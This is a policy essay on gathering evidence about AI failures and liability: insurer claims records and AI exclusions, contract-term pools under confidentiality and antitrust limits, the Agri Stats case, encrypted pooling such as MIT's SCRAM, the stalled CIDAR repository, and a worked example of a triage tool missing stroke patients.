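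The US government has collected records of malpractice payments in the National Practitioner Data Bank since 1990. Insurers must report payments made for individual practitioners, but not payments made only for an organisation, so a payment for a clinic's mistake wouldn't appear if no doctor was part of the claim. The government publishes a version of the data without names. In 2011 it withdrew this file for about two months after a Kansas City Star reporter matched records in it to court cases and identified a doctor. It then restored the file with a rule against identifying anyone.

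A pool of closed AI claims could have the same problem, especially if a lawsuit had already put the provider's name in the newspapers. It would also be slow, because a claim can take years to close. Many injured patients never make a claim.

### What insurers know about AI losses

Insurers see losses that never reach a court or a newspaper, so their records might show how often AI fails. They publish useful figures on cyber claims. Allianz Commercial (2025), Allianz's business insurance arm, reported around 300 cyber claims in the first half of 2025, about as many as a year earlier, while the overall severity of claims fell by more than half. Data theft was involved in 40% of its large claims by value.

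There is no similar series for AI. In November 2026 Allianz Commercial said that, based on its claims data, AI wouldn't be among the 20 largest causes of loss for commercial insurers, even though businesses ranked AI second in its annual survey of risks. According to LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), the company was tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros. But Allianz warned that insurers may record some AI losses as cyber, product liability, crime, or directors' and officers' claims (lawsuits against a company's managers). *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) adds that most insurers aren't yet set up to track AI-driven claims, and that employees may use AI tools without telling their employer.

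Allianz Commercial calls the confirmed losses the tip of the iceberg. It sells insurance, so it benefits if businesses believe this. The count may also be low because AI hasn't caused many large insured losses yet. Allianz's own *AI Risk* suggests that losses may be lagging behind adoption. We can't determine from the claims data how much each explanation contributes unless someone checks a sample of old claims for AI involvement.

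Insurers can also count a loss as AI-related when there was no AI incident. Allianz Commercial, for example, includes shareholder lawsuits over misleading statements about AI. If a company exaggerates what its chatbot can do and its share price falls, the insurer may have an AI-related claim even though the chatbot never failed. A useful claims record would separate these cases from those in which an AI system failed.

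*The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts*, from the law firm Honigman, cites early reports that one in five commercial insurers had an AI-related loss in 2025 and that only about half of those losses were fully covered. The first figure is a share of insurers, so it doesn't show how many losses there were.

### How exclusions change the record

Insurers are now limiting their exposure to AI. In 2025 ISO, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes them:

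| Exclusion | What the policy stops covering when the harm arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under products and completed-operations cover |

By November 2026, more than 60 US insurance groups had filed to use AI exclusions, but not all had put them into effect, according to Phillips (2026), in *Viewpoint*. Other insurers don't mention AI in their policies, which leaves customers unsure whether they have cover. Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to sell underwriters evidence about AI risk, thinks insurers are removing AI cover faster than they are adding it, Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*.

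The clinic might have trouble telling whether an exclusion applies. Honigman says ISO's definition of generative AI includes nearly any system that can produce text, images, audio, video or code. A triage system that writes only "routine" or "urgent" might count as generative AI. Even if the clinic's general policy excluded the injury, its malpractice policy might cover it.

AI exclusions will probably make claims data harder to interpret. A customer without cover has little reason to file a claim. A customer who files one has a reason to blame an employee and not mention the AI, because a broad exclusion could let the insurer refuse the claim even if human error was the main cause. But insurers that exclude AI will have to start asking whether it was involved.

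Suppose one insurer's customers have 200 losses a year that involve AI. At first they claim for all of them, but the insurer recognises AI in only 25%, so it records 50 AI losses. Then exclusions lead customers to stop claiming for half of the losses. The insurer also adds a question about AI to its claim form and recognises AI in 80% of the remaining 100 claims, so it records 80. The recorded number has risen by 60%, although customers have had the same number of losses and made half as many claims.

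Insurers could fix much of this by recording refused claims as well as paid ones, and by marking AI's role separately from the type of policy, so that a claim could be both "malpractice" and "AI involved." Policies written specifically for AI should produce better data, because the insurer has to define what it covers, but Honigman notes that few companies have bought them. Honigman also suggests that captives (insurers that businesses own to cover their own risks) could collect AI incident data. A hospital group with a captive might be a good place to start, since the same organisation would hold both the incident reports and the claims.

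### Does a non-disclosure clause allow it?

Sharing the clinic's contract may breach its non-disclosure clause even if the pool removes the clinic's name. If the clause protects "the terms of this agreement," the clinic may breach it as soon as it sends the contract, because the pool's staff will read the terms before removing anything. If the clause protects only information that the provider has marked confidential, the clinic may be free to share the rest.

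Many confidentiality clauses let a customer show the contract to its lawyers, accountants or insurers, but that doesn't automatically let an adviser put the terms into a database for other customers. The clinic could answer the pool's questions itself and send only "cap, 1.0 times annual fees," but it would still be disclosing a term. The provider would probably struggle to prove that one anonymous entry had cost it money, but a small clinic might still not want to risk the dispute.

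The safest solution is to ask the provider for permission. Future contracts could allow either party to share the terms with a named pool that publishes only de-identified results. Large public hospitals are in the best position to insist on this. A law requiring customers to submit their contracts could make existing agreements available too, since non-disclosure clauses usually allow disclosures required by law.

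### Why competition law limits what competitors share

A pool that obtained everyone's permission could still break competition law. If rival providers can see each other's terms, a provider that offers a generous liability cap may learn it doesn't need to. The providers might all settle on the least generous terms without ever agreeing to.

Liability caps affect what a customer gets for its money, even though they aren't prices. Suppose the clinic has a 1% chance each year of a $1 million loss for which the provider is responsible. Raising the cap from $200,000 to $1 million is worth 0.01 × $800,000 = $8,000 a year to the clinic, the same as a 4% discount on its fees. If providers coordinated to keep the cap low, the clinic would lose that value.

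US competition authorities used to offer a fairly clear rule. In a policy statement, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission said that, except in extraordinary circumstances, they wouldn't challenge surveys of healthcare prices and wages that met these conditions:

- A third party, such as a university, government agency or trade association, managed the survey.
- The data were more than three months old.
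- At least five organisations contributed to each published statistic.
- No contributor accounted for more than 25% of a statistic, by weight.
- Nobody could use the results to identify what a particular organisation charged or paid.

This "safety zone" covered only healthcare, but businesses in other industries used it to design their data exchanges, according to Winston & Strawn's *No More Antitrust Safety Zones Part II*. The Department of Justice withdrew the statement in February 2023, and the FTC followed that July. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Withdraws Healthcare Enforcement Policy Statements* called the policies outdated and said they might be too permissive about sharing information. Hogan Lovells' *FTC joins DOJ in rescinding health care antitrust policies* concluded that no guidance remained on which exchanges the authorities would presume legal.

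Surveys can still be legal without the safety zone, because the authorities judge each exchange by its likely effects. A cautious pool can still follow the old conditions, but doing so no longer guarantees that the authorities won't intervene.

### The Agri Stats case

The US government's case against Agri Stats shows what worries the authorities. Agri Stats collected detailed data from competing chicken, pork and turkey companies and sold them reports on each other's prices, costs and production. According to the government's complaint, reprinted in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), the reports were only "loosely anonymized," and meat companies used them to raise prices and limit production. Agri Stats sold its reports only to companies that supplied complete data and refused to sell them to restaurants and other meat buyers.

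In May 2026 the government filed a proposed settlement that would let Agri Stats continue with restrictions. It would have to stop sharing sales reports among competing meat companies, and offer most of its remaining information to the public on reasonable terms. The rules on group size and age are looser than those of the old safety zone:

| | Former safety zone | Proposed Agri Stats settlement |
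|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of contributors | 5 | 3 |
| Largest share for one contributor | 25% | 70% |
| Age of the data | More than 3 months | At least 45 days on average |

The limits on contributors apply to reports covering at least half of US sales in the relevant part of the market. The settlement binds only Agri Stats, so an AI contract pool shouldn't treat these limits as a new safety zone. The limits also don't protect anonymity well. Suppose three companies supply 70%, 29% and 1% of the data behind an average. The company with 29% can subtract its own figures, and almost all of the remaining data will belong to the largest company. The old 25% limit would make this much harder.

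A pool of clinics must protect providers as well as contributors. Five clinics could each supply 20% of the contracts and meet the old conditions, but if all five bought from the same provider, the "average" cap would reveal that provider's terms to its competitors. The pool should therefore also require each statistic to cover several providers. Only about five developers sell the most advanced models, so this rule would often leave nothing to publish about them. Clinics could also create a legal problem if they used the pool to agree not to accept a cap below a certain level.

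### What the authorities may do next

The FTC and the Department of Justice also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked the public what should replace the guidelines, including what to say about data sharing. They were still working on new guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

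American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* proposed a new safety zone that would require a minimum number of companies, limit each company's share, or both. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which generally opposes regulation, wants safe harbours for sharing information about AI safety and cybersecurity. Those safe harbours could help an incident exchange like SAFE, but they wouldn't necessarily cover liability caps.

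In November, the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still asking for guidance. Most opposed a special exemption for AI companies that cooperate on safety, and one warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Several recommended business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The organizers of a contract pool could request such a letter before collecting any data.

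### Who would contribute

The earlier example of ten clinics suggested that a pool should admit only contributors. The Agri Stats complaint makes that solution look riskier. Agri Stats's "give-to-get" rule also kept information from customers who could have used it to bargain. If providers formed a pool with the same rule, they would gain an advantage over every clinic.

A pool run for clinics could publish its main tables to everyone and give contributors extra help, such as a private comparison of their own contract with the published results. This is a weaker incentive to contribute than limiting the tables to contributors, but the Agri Stats case suggests that open access has some legal benefit. The Justice Department allowed an Agri Stats subsidiary to continue its price reports much as before, noting that they were less detailed and available to all interested parties.

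The easiest contributors to recruit may be organisations that already hold many contracts. SRS Acquiom was already working on thousands of companies' deals, so it didn't need those companies to volunteer. Hospital purchasing groups, insurers and law firms could supply AI contracts in a similar way, if their clients allowed it. But their clients probably negotiate harder than a clinic that accepts standard terms online, so the pool would make the average customer's terms look better than they are. Reporting negotiated agreements separately from standard forms, as TermScout did, could reduce this bias.

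### Could typical terms become permanent?

Publishing the terms most contracts contain could make it harder to negotiate different ones. Legal Evolution presents its figures partly as advice, saying that, except in extraordinary circumstances, customers shouldn't spend resources asking for unlimited liability and vendors shouldn't ask for caps below 12 months' fees. It expects market data to make contracts simpler and more standard, which would reduce both sides' legal fees.

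For AI, the standard liability cap could have little to do with the size of the risk. Vendors and customers settled on a cap of 12 months' fees in ordinary software contracts, and nobody has enough data on AI losses to know whether it suits a system that sorts cancer referrals. If every clinic's lawyer learns that 12 months is the market standard, a vendor can cite the table to refuse a higher cap, and the next year's table will show even more contracts with the same cap.

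The same data could also weaken the standard. A clinic that sees only vendors' forms might think exceptions to the cap are unusual, since fewer than half of the forms contain any. But more than three-quarters of the negotiated agreements do. A small clinic could use that figure to ask for an exception it might not have known about.

Which effect is stronger may depend on what the pool publishes. A single "typical cap" can easily become a rule. Customers would have better reasons to ask for something different if they saw the full range of caps, the exceptions other customers obtained, and the losses those customers later suffered. To test this, a pool could give the full range to a randomly chosen half of its member clinics before their next negotiations, give the other half only the typical cap, and compare the contracts they sign.

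## One AI failure under both models, and how the records could be linked

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. In March the provider updates the tool, and it starts ranking some stroke patients as low priority. Staff blame the resulting delays in treatment on a shortage of beds. In June a nurse compares the rankings with the final diagnoses and finds 14 stroke patients whom the tool had ranked as low priority.

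Compensation, extra treatment and the investigation cost the hospital $3 million. The contract caps the provider's liability at one year's fees, or $200,000. So the provider pays less than 7% of the loss, and the hospital or its insurers pay the other $2.8 million.

### What the hospital would send to each scheme

The hospital could describe the failure to a patient safety organisation under legal protection. Its report would cover how the tool ranked the 14 patients, which version was running, how badly the delays harmed them and how the nurse found the fault. A good form would also have a field for the number of patients the tool had ranked since the update. If that number was 20,000, the tool missed 7 stroke patients per 10,000 people it ranked. But there is no obvious reason for a safety form to cover the liability cap.

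The hospital could also send its contract to an anonymized contract database. The staff there would record the product type (triage tool), the year, a fee range, and a liability cap of 1.0 times annual fees with no exception for personal injury. The record would be the same if the tool had never missed anyone.

Even if every hospital did both, nobody could tell whether low caps go with worse failures. Suppose 100 hospitals use such tools, and half of them have low caps. The contract database publishes that figure, and the patient safety organisation publishes that 30 of the hospitals had a serious failure. Both of these situations fit the published figures:

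| | Failures at the 50 hospitals with low caps | Failures at the 50 hospitals with high caps |
|---|---|---|
| Caps make no difference | 15 | 15 |
| Low caps go with more failures | 25 | 5 |

In the second situation, a hospital with a low cap was five times as likely to have a serious failure. To find out which situation is real, somebody has to know which contract each incident belongs to.

Linked records still wouldn't prove that low caps cause failures. A provider may insist on a low cap because it knows the hospital will use the tool for unusually sick patients. Large hospitals may negotiate higher caps and also have more staff to notice mistakes, which would make high caps look dangerous. Researchers would need to compare hospitals of similar size that use the tools for similar patients.

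| | Protected incident reports | Anonymized contract database |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | What failed, and perhaps why | Who agreed to pay if something failed |
| Incentive to contribute | Legal protection and lessons from other hospitals | Better information for the next negotiation |
| Missing cases | Failures that nobody noticed or that staff blamed on something else | Contracts that customers feared to share, side letters and actual payments |
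| Risk of re-identification | High for unusual failures or ones in the news | High for unusual terms and in markets with few providers |
| Use to regulators | Early warning of a hazard, often without the company's name | Evidence that providers are passing risk to customers, but not that a product is dangerous |
| Use to injured people | Safer care for later patients, but little help with a claim | Almost none |

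### Linking the records without publishing names

A detailed plan for separating records from names already exists for cyber incidents. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) paper *Overcoming Perceived Obstacles to Sharing into a Cyber Incident Data Repository* (2015) sets out the ideas of a working group of insurers, companies' security chiefs and other specialists that the department brought together. Each incident would get a random code in place of the company's name. Contributors would send their data to one server, and an administrator would move it by hand to another, because the first server's logs could reveal who had connected to it. The administrators would keep a separate list matching codes to companies, in case they later had a reason to link them.

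The same plan could link the hospital's two records:

1. An office that holds no other data gives the hospital a random code, such as H4821, and gives the provider another. It keeps the only list of whom the codes belong to.
2. The patient safety organisation and the contract database remove all names and send their records to a trusted intermediary under those codes.
3. The intermediary joins the records that share a code.
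4. Approved researchers study the joined records on the intermediary's computers and can't take copies away.
5. The intermediary checks every result before release and removes any that covers too few hospitals or providers.

The incident also needs its own code. If the March update caused missed strokes at ten hospitals, researchers should be able to see that the ten reports describe one fault. The DHS working group recommended this for cases such as a cloud provider losing ten customers' data.

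The group also suggested that academics, insurers and security chiefs should each see different information. It worried that insurers could use pooled data to raise prices for a whole industry or refuse to cover its most common incidents. Hospitals might have the same worry about sharing records of AI failures.

The list of codes is the weakest point. If the office destroys it, nobody can go back to the hospital to check a strange report, and the working group warned that anonymous data might become impossible to verify. If the office keeps the list, a patient's lawyer could ask a court for it. The group therefore suggested a law to protect contributors from subpoenas. For AI incidents, the law would also have to preserve the hospital's existing protection when the report goes to the intermediary.

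### Why three providers are too few

Removing names does little to hide providers' identities in a small market. Suppose only three companies sell emergency triage tools, and each offers all its customers the same cap. Comparing low caps with high caps splits the three providers into two groups, so one group contains a single provider. If only one provider offers a low cap, and it has ten hospital customers, the "failure rate under low caps" is that provider's failure rate. A rule requiring data from at least five hospitals wouldn't stop the intermediary from publishing it, because ten contributed.

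A single total can also reveal too much. Suppose the intermediary publishes only that the three providers had 12 serious failures last year. Provider A knows it had 3, and newspapers have covered all 7 of B's, so A can work out that C had 2.

The intermediary could require every figure to cover five providers, but then it could publish nothing about triage tools. It could combine triage tools with other medical AI, but the combined figure would tell a hospital little about the tool it wants to buy.

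Three providers are also too few to show whether caps affect failure rates, even for a researcher with every record. If caps had no effect, the provider with the lowest cap would still have the highest failure rate one time in three. Researchers could instead compare hospitals that negotiated different caps with the same provider. This would hide the providers better, but if all the hospitals run the same software, one hospital's cap probably has little effect on how carefully the provider tests that software.

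### Adding up encrypted records at MIT

MIT's Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement (SCRAM) project has shown that companies can pool sensitive records without letting anyone read them. It collects data on cyberattacks, the losses they caused and the security measures that failed.

People can add up numbers while keeping each one secret. For example, three hospitals have losses of $3 million, $1 million and $2 million. The first adds a secret random number, say 57, to its 3 and passes on 60. The second adds 1 and passes on 61, and the third adds 2 and returns 63 to the first. The first hospital subtracts 57 and announces a total of $6 million. SCRAM uses encryption instead, which gives much stronger protection. Each company encrypts a spreadsheet, and a central server adds up the matching cells without being able to read them. Nobody can see the totals until every company has used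 its own key to help decrypt them.

MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* reports that the original round covered 50 incidents at seven large companies averaging 50,000 employees. A later paper on the project counts six companies. The companies answered questions about nearly 200 security measures. Three kinds of failure had each cost them more than $1 million in total: failing to stop malware, letting attackers communicate through unauthorised ports, and managing security logs badly. Yet every company had said that it blocked unauthorised ports. An AI pool that asked hospitals only whether staff check a tool's rankings could get equally misleading answers.

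Recruiting companies was hard even with this protection. According to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*, many of those the researchers approached were interested but wanted to see the first results before contributing.

More organisations joined later rounds. In *Mind the Gap*, Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues collected data from 25 large US organisations in one industry for January 2021 to June 2023. Three of them reported four incidents, which cost $580,000 in total. That is 4 ÷ (25 × 2.5) = 0.064 incidents per organisation per year, at an average of $145,000 each, so the expected loss was about $9,280 per organisation per year.

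With only four incidents, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.02 and 0.16. The participants had expected much larger losses, and several suspected that organisations willing to join such a study take better care of their security. *Municipal cyber risk modeling using cryptographic computing to inform cyber policymaking* (Baral, Reynolds and colleagues) used data from 83 municipalities. *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (Weitzner, 2024) gives a municipality's average risk as a 1.6% chance of an incident each year, with an average loss of about $158,000.

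### What SCRAM could not show

SCRAM had security and loss data from the same organisations, which is the kind of link AI research needs. But it released only separate totals for security and for losses, so the researchers couldn't tell whether organisations with weak security had lost more.

Reynolds and colleagues assumed that organisations with weaker security had larger losses. They assigned the largest loss to an imaginary organisation with security 30% below average and the smallest to one 15% above average, then drew a curve through those points and the average. Their forecast that a poorly protected organisation would lose over five times the average therefore comes largely from that assumption. They acknowledge that the process is imprecise and say that tools to calculate the real correlation were still in development.

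For liability caps, the hospital can link the records itself, because it already has both its contract and its incident file. It would put a 1 in one of four boxes: low cap with a serious failure, low cap without one, high cap with a serious failure, or high cap without one. SCRAM can already add up yes-or-no entries like these. The totals would show whether the 30 failures split 15 and 15 or 25 and 5 between low and high caps, and no intermediary would need to hold the records.

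This would work only for questions the researchers had thought of in advance. They couldn't look at an odd entry and ask the hospital about it, and a hospital that had missed its own failures would put itself in the wrong category.

Encryption also doesn't protect what people can work out from the totals. Of the three organisations that reported losses in the 25-member round, one lost between $5,000 and $50,000, and the other two each lost between $50,000 and $500,000. Suppose one of those two had lost $200,000. It could subtract its own loss and the range for the smallest loss from the $580,000 total, and conclude that the other had lost between $330,000 and $375,000.

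Magrefty's *Advancing SCRAM* shows mathematically that the project's totals reveal sensitive information about individual participants. It also finds that existing fixes work badly on small datasets and proposes new ones, including a version of randomized response.

In the basic method, each hospital secretly flips a coin before saying whether it had a serious failure. On heads it tells the truth. On tails it flips again and uses the result to pick its answer. If 30 of 100 hospitals had a failure, about 40 will say yes. Researchers know that about 25 of those came from the second flip, so they subtract 25 and double the remaining 15 to get 30. Nobody can tell whether a particular hospital's "yes" was true. But the margin of error is about 17 hospitals either way. With 10 hospitals, of which 3 had a failure, the margin is about 5, which makes the estimate almost worthless.

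### The federal repository that never got going

The US government also tried to design an anonymous pool of data on cyber incidents, called CIDAR. The idea came out of talks on cyber insurance that DHS began in 2012. Insurers wanted to charge well-protected companies less but didn't have the data to set prices. DHS (2014) reports that companies had told their insurers about incidents, but most were afraid to report them publicly. Many participants at the DHS session wanted a secure way to pool this information anonymously.

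The working group spent 2015 planning the repository. It chose 16 categories of data and listed eight obstacles to sharing. By April 2017 the pilot was running late, according to Route Fifty's *DHS preps Cyber Incident Data Repository* (2017). The organisers planned to remove companies' names but show details such as their revenue and number of employees, so that users could compare similar companies. Those two numbers would probably identify many large companies.

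CIDAR then became a small proof of concept at NIST. NIST's *Cyber Incident Data Analysis Repository (CIDAR)* describes a voluntary online survey that takes about 45 minutes. In April 2025, the page still listed the survey's federal approval as expiring on June 30, 2025. Nobody seems to have published a substantial dataset from the survey. CISA's *Cybersecurity Insurance* page, archived in December 2020, still presented whether anyone should develop a new repository as an open question.

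There doesn't seem to be an official explanation of what went wrong, but the incentives were poor from the start. Matt Shabat, who led the project, said in Nextgov's *The Government Wants a Thriving Cyber Insurance Market* (2017) that insurers might need 10 to 15 years of data before it helped them. Companies could compare themselves with others sooner, but only after enough of them had joined. Meanwhile, each contributor would have to spend staff time, get its lawyers' approval and accept some risk of a subpoena. The working group had predicted that companies would be reluctant to contribute first and that those contributing the most might leave if others contributed little.

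It had also predicted that companies would insist on a repository the federal government didn't own or run. NIST, which hosted the survey, is a federal agency, the kind of host the group had warned against.

SCRAM avoided some of these problems. The researchers approached companies directly and didn't ask them to trust whoever ran the server. In the 25-member round, each participant also got a private comparison with the rest of the group. An AI pool should probably start the same way, with a few dozen hospitals that each get something useful within a year. Waiting 15 years for enough data would make even less sense for AI, because by then nobody would be using the products that had failed.

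Congress later turned to compulsory reporting. Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* describes a 2022 law that tells CISA to require reports of cyberattacks and ransom payments, partly to create a central repository. A federal commission had proposed a Bureau of Cyber Statistics in March 2020, but CyberScoop reported more than two years later that nothing had happened. The security researchers Adam Shostack and Steve Bellovin told another commission that 25 years of calls for a cyber equivalent of the US transport accident board had failed. That failure is itself worth studying, they argued, according to Shostack, in *Why Don't We Have an Incident Repository?*

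### Naming serious cases but not near misses

Anonymous totals can protect a company that keeps failing. Suppose ten providers sell triage tools and one caused 9 of last year's 12 serious failures. If a pool publishes only the total, hospitals see an average of roughly one failure per provider. They can't tell which company is the worst, so it loses no customers.

A tiered scheme would answer much of this objection. A regulator would publish every confirmed serious failure, such as the 14 missed strokes, and name the provider, product, version and cause. If a nurse corrected a wrong ranking before it caused harm, the hospital would report a near miss under a code, and the public would see only totals and lessons.

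The reporting decision described earlier supports this division. Legal protection makes little difference when a failure is very likely to come out anyway, and serious harm often leads to complaints, death certificates and lawsuits. Naming serious cases might therefore deter fewer reports, and in a market of three providers the intermediary probably couldn't keep them anonymous even if it tried. A near miss that only one nurse noticed leaves few traces, so researchers depend much more on that nurse's willingness to report it.

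NASA's reporting scheme for US aviation similarly protects reports of mistakes but not of accidents, and it still receives thousands of reports a month. But most come from pilots, who have less to gain from hiding a fault than a company does.

Companies would have a reason to describe serious cases as near misses, so the law should define a serious case by what happened to the patient, such as death, lasting injury or the need for extra treatment, and not by the provider's opinion of its product. Inspectors could compare a sample of near-miss reports with the patients' records. Some cases would still be hard to classify, because a stroke patient might have suffered the same injury without the delay.

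Naming products without saying how much each was used could also mislead hospitals, because a widely used product may have more failures but a lower failure rate. The regulator should publish usage figures for each product alongside the list of failures.

A provider could also have 40 near misses from the same fault and stay anonymous until somebody died. If the intermediary kept seeing the same provider's code, it could ask the office holding the separate list of codes to warn the provider, and then to alert the regulator if the provider didn't fix the fault. The law behind SafeOCS, the offshore drilling scheme, wouldn't allow this.

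A simple limit on reported near misses would be easy to avoid, since a company that knew its fifth report would bring in the regulator might stop at four. It would be better to bring in the regulator when a fault recurs after the provider said it was fixed. The scheme would have to announce this rule before collecting any reports, because reporting can fall sharply when confidentiality is lost, as it did in Danish aviation.

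The public notice of a serious case could also include the liability cap and how much of the loss the provider paid. For the missed strokes, it would show that the provider had paid $200,000 of the $3 million loss. Most non-disclosure clauses that cover the contract's terms would forbid this, so the law would have to override them for serious cases. Near misses cost too little to reach most caps, so their contracts could stay private.
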